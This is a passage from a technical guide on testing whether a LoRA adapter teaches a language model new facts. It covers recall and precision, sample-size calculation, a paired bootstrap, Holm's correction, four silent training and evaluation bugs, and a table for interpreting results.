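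The number of facts the knowledge adapter added is less clear. Its output contains six more true claims than the control's but only three more than the base model's, because the control's short outputs lowered its recall. Three is the safer estimate. The team can narrow the range by running the arms again with a request for a fixed length, such as 200 words.

A fixed length also guards against the opposite mistake, because a model can raise its recall just by writing more. On the open questions in *Beyond Precision*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the most claims of six models and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o mini wrote about a third fewer claims and had a recall of 42.6% and a precision of 38.6%.

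The averages also don't show which facts changed. The knowledge adapter's 18 true claims could be the base model's 15 plus three new ones, or ten of those 15 plus eight new ones. In the second case, the adapter has taught the model more than the difference in averages, but the model has also stopped stating five facts it used to state. The team can check this by recording which reference facts each arm stated. Some of these changes will be due to chance, since the base model won't mention exactly the same facts twice, so the team should compare two runs of the base model in the same way.

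Retrieved text produced 24 true claims, compared with 18 for the adapter alone. Using both produced one more true claim than the text alone, which might come from the adapter's facts or from better use of the text. A sixth arm, with a control adapter and the same text, would help distinguish these explanations.

Suppose that, on the unrelated subjects, the base model makes 30 claims per article, 22 of them true, and both adapters make 20 claims, 16 of them true. Precision rises from 73% to 80%, but recall falls from 55% to 40%. In this case the knowledge adapter has learned the archive's brief style as well as its facts, and it writes at length only about the chemists in the archive. Leaving it on for all requests would lose six true claims per article on unrelated subjects.

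### How many subjects the test needs

Some biographies will come out better than others by luck, so the team needs enough subjects for real differences to stand out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number, which simplifies here to

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest difference in recall that the team wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation, across subjects, of the difference in recall between the two arms. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

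Say the team wants to detect a gain of two facts in 40, so δ is 0.05, and a small trial run suggests that *s* is 0.20:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.04}{0.0025} \approx 126$$

The 150 chemists are therefore enough, but detecting a gain of one fact would take about 500 subjects. The value of *s* is plausible, because the confidence interval that Pulici and colleagues report for their adapters' cloze gain over 150 articles implies a standard deviation of about 0.24, with only three facts per article.

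The formula uses differences within each subject because obscure chemists are hard for every arm. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes much of this shared difficulty, which would otherwise add noise.

The team can't treat its 6,000 reference facts as independent results, because a model that knows one fact about Renholm is more likely to know others. On DROP, where groups of questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

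A paired bootstrap handles this by resampling whole subjects. It estimates how much the result would vary with a different set of chemists:

1. For each chemist, subtract the controls' average recall from the knowledge adapter's recall.
2. Draw 150 chemists at random from the 150, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the chemists drawn.
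4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 averages.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

With only five chemists, for example, the differences might be 7, 5, 8, 4 and 6 facts, which average 6 facts, or 15 points of recall. One draw might pick the second chemist twice, the third not at all and the others once each. The average is then (7 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 6)/5 = 5.4 facts, or 13.5 points.

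With 150 chemists and *s* at 0.20, the interval for the knowledge adapter's 15-point lead over the controls would run from about 12 to 18 points, and the interval for its 7.5-point lead over the base model would run from about 4 to 11. With 30 chemists, the interval for the smaller lead would run from roughly 0 to 15, and the team could hardly tell whether the adapter had added anything. Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that this kind of interval is also too narrow in small samples, so the real uncertainty would be even larger.

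Asking for several biographies of each chemist and averaging their scores reduces the noise further. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, because that can also change the average score.

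Five arms make ten pairs. If the arms did not differ, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would still produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, offers Holm's correction. This correction compares the smallest of the ten *p*-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for whether any of several models differ, which reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are only two. The team can avoid most of the problem by naming its main comparisons before it sees any results. Here those would be the knowledge adapter's recall against the controls' and against the base model's.

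Two further comparisons test the method itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends comparing a model with itself. If two runs of the base model differ by more than their interval allows, something other than the adapter is changing the scores. The retrieval arm checks whether the test can detect an improvement. If putting the right biography in the prompt doesn't raise recall, the team should suspect the search, the prompt or the judge before drawing any conclusion about adapters.

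### Four errors that produce clean results

Pulici and colleagues found four mistakes in their own experiments. None stopped a run or raised an error message, and each led to a result the team was ready to report. Anyone running this test could make the same mistakes.

The training library, Hugging Face's TRL, cut off many of the answers. By default, it keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each training example. The examples put the article first and the answer last, so for 44% of the articles, the adapter trained on no answer tokens. Adapters trained without the articles had short examples that were not cut. They scored 0.168 higher on the open-book test than adapters trained with the articles, which made the articles look harmful. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the adapters trained without the articles scored 0.049 lower. The cut affected 80% of the biology articles and only 4% of the law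 articles, so its effect could also have been mistaken for a difference between fields.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for version 1.12.0, lists the same default. With it, the archive's adapter would never learn about the last years of the chemists with the longest biographies. The team should count the tokens in every training example, set the limit above the longest, and read the end of a few examples after the program has prepared them. Packing, which combines short examples to save memory, also discards whatever exceeds the limit by default, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, though another setting splits long examples instead.

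A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and a value of 1.0 turns it off. Pulici and colleagues first set it to 1.1 and later removed it, but some scores saved from earlier runs still reflected it, so their files mixed scores with and without the penalty. They attributed the variation to randomness in the compressed model, but all 150 scores repeated exactly when the setting stayed the same. The mixture also made one way of merging adapters appear to score 1.006 times as high as the separate adapters it replaced, when the true figure was 0.994.

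The penalty could do more harm in a test of long answers. In most current language models, it also applies to the words in the prompt by default. It would therefore make the retrieval arms less likely to copy names and dates from the passages, and the adapter would look better by comparison. The team should set the penalty to 1.0 in every arm and save the settings with each score.

The program that merged the adapters weakened them too much, which matters only to teams that train many adapters, such as one per biography, and then combine them. Averaging *N* adapters should leave each one's correction at 1/*N* of its strength. The program divided both of a LoRA's matrices by *N*, which left each correction at 1/*N*². With eight adapters, that is 1/64 instead of 1/8. As the number of merged adapters grew from 4 to 32, open-book scores fell smoothly from 82% to 62% of what the separate adapters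 achieved. Pulici and colleagues took this for a natural effect of merging. With the right scaling, the merged adapters achieved 95% to 101% of the separate adapters' scores.

One way to catch this error is to merge a trained adapter with *N* − 1 adapters whose weights are all zero, which should give exactly 1/*N* of the original correction. Merging *N* identical copies would not catch it, because averaging *N* copies of each matrix gives the original matrix, so the faulty program would appear to work.

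The last mistake was a mismatch in numerical precision, the number of bits that store each weight. Pulici and colleagues trained their adapters on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight, but first ran the cloze probe with each adapter merged into a 16-bit copy. This inflated the adapters' gain by 0.045 over the correct value of 0.094. It also made adapters trained on a template of six facts seem to have learned something, but their corrected gain was not clearly above zero. The base model's score barely changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. Every arm of the test should run at the precision used to train the adapter.

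### Reading the pattern of results

Once the runs are sound, the team can compare the arms to see what the adapter did:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| On its own subjects, the knowledge adapter has higher recall than the base model and the controls, and its precision is no lower | The adapter added facts | Confirm that the new true claims appear in its training documents |
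| False claims fall and true claims stay about the same, on trained and unrelated subjects alike | More caution | Ask the base model to state only what it is sure of, and see if it does as well |
| Claims and recall fall while precision rises, for the controls too | Shorter text | Ask every arm for the same length |
| Claims and recall rise while precision falls | Longer text with more guesses | Ask every arm for the same length |
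| The knowledge adapter is no better than the controls without retrieved text, but improves on the base model with it | Better reading of supplied text | Give a control adapter the same text and see if it gains as much |
| On unrelated subjects, true claims fall at a fixed length, or the model writes about made-up people it used to decline | Damage elsewhere | See if the controls have the same problem |

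Several patterns can occur together, as when the archive's adapter added facts about its own chemists but shortened the model's text about everything else. If the controls show the same damage, the cause is probably the training method, such as too high a learning rate or training answers that are too short. If only the knowledge adapter shows it, the facts it was trained on may be interfering with facts the model had already learned.

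Damage is the hardest pattern to rule out, because a small test can easily miss it. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, such as two points of recall on unrelated subjects, and call the adapter safe only if the confidence interval excludes losses that large or larger. With *s* at 0.20, the test would typically need nearly 400 unrelated subjects, not 150, to pass even an adapter that did no harm.

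Standard benchmarks can test other skills with less effort. *Where Should a Document Live* used four benchmarks, covering school maths, programming, following instructions and general knowledge. LoRA caused no serious losses on them. Cartridges, which store a document as a trained block of the model's working memory, answered questions about the documents more accurately than LoRA. However, they lowered the benchmark scores by 6% overall and by 13% on programming. A test that covered only the documents would have ranked Cartridges ahead of LoRA and missed these losses.
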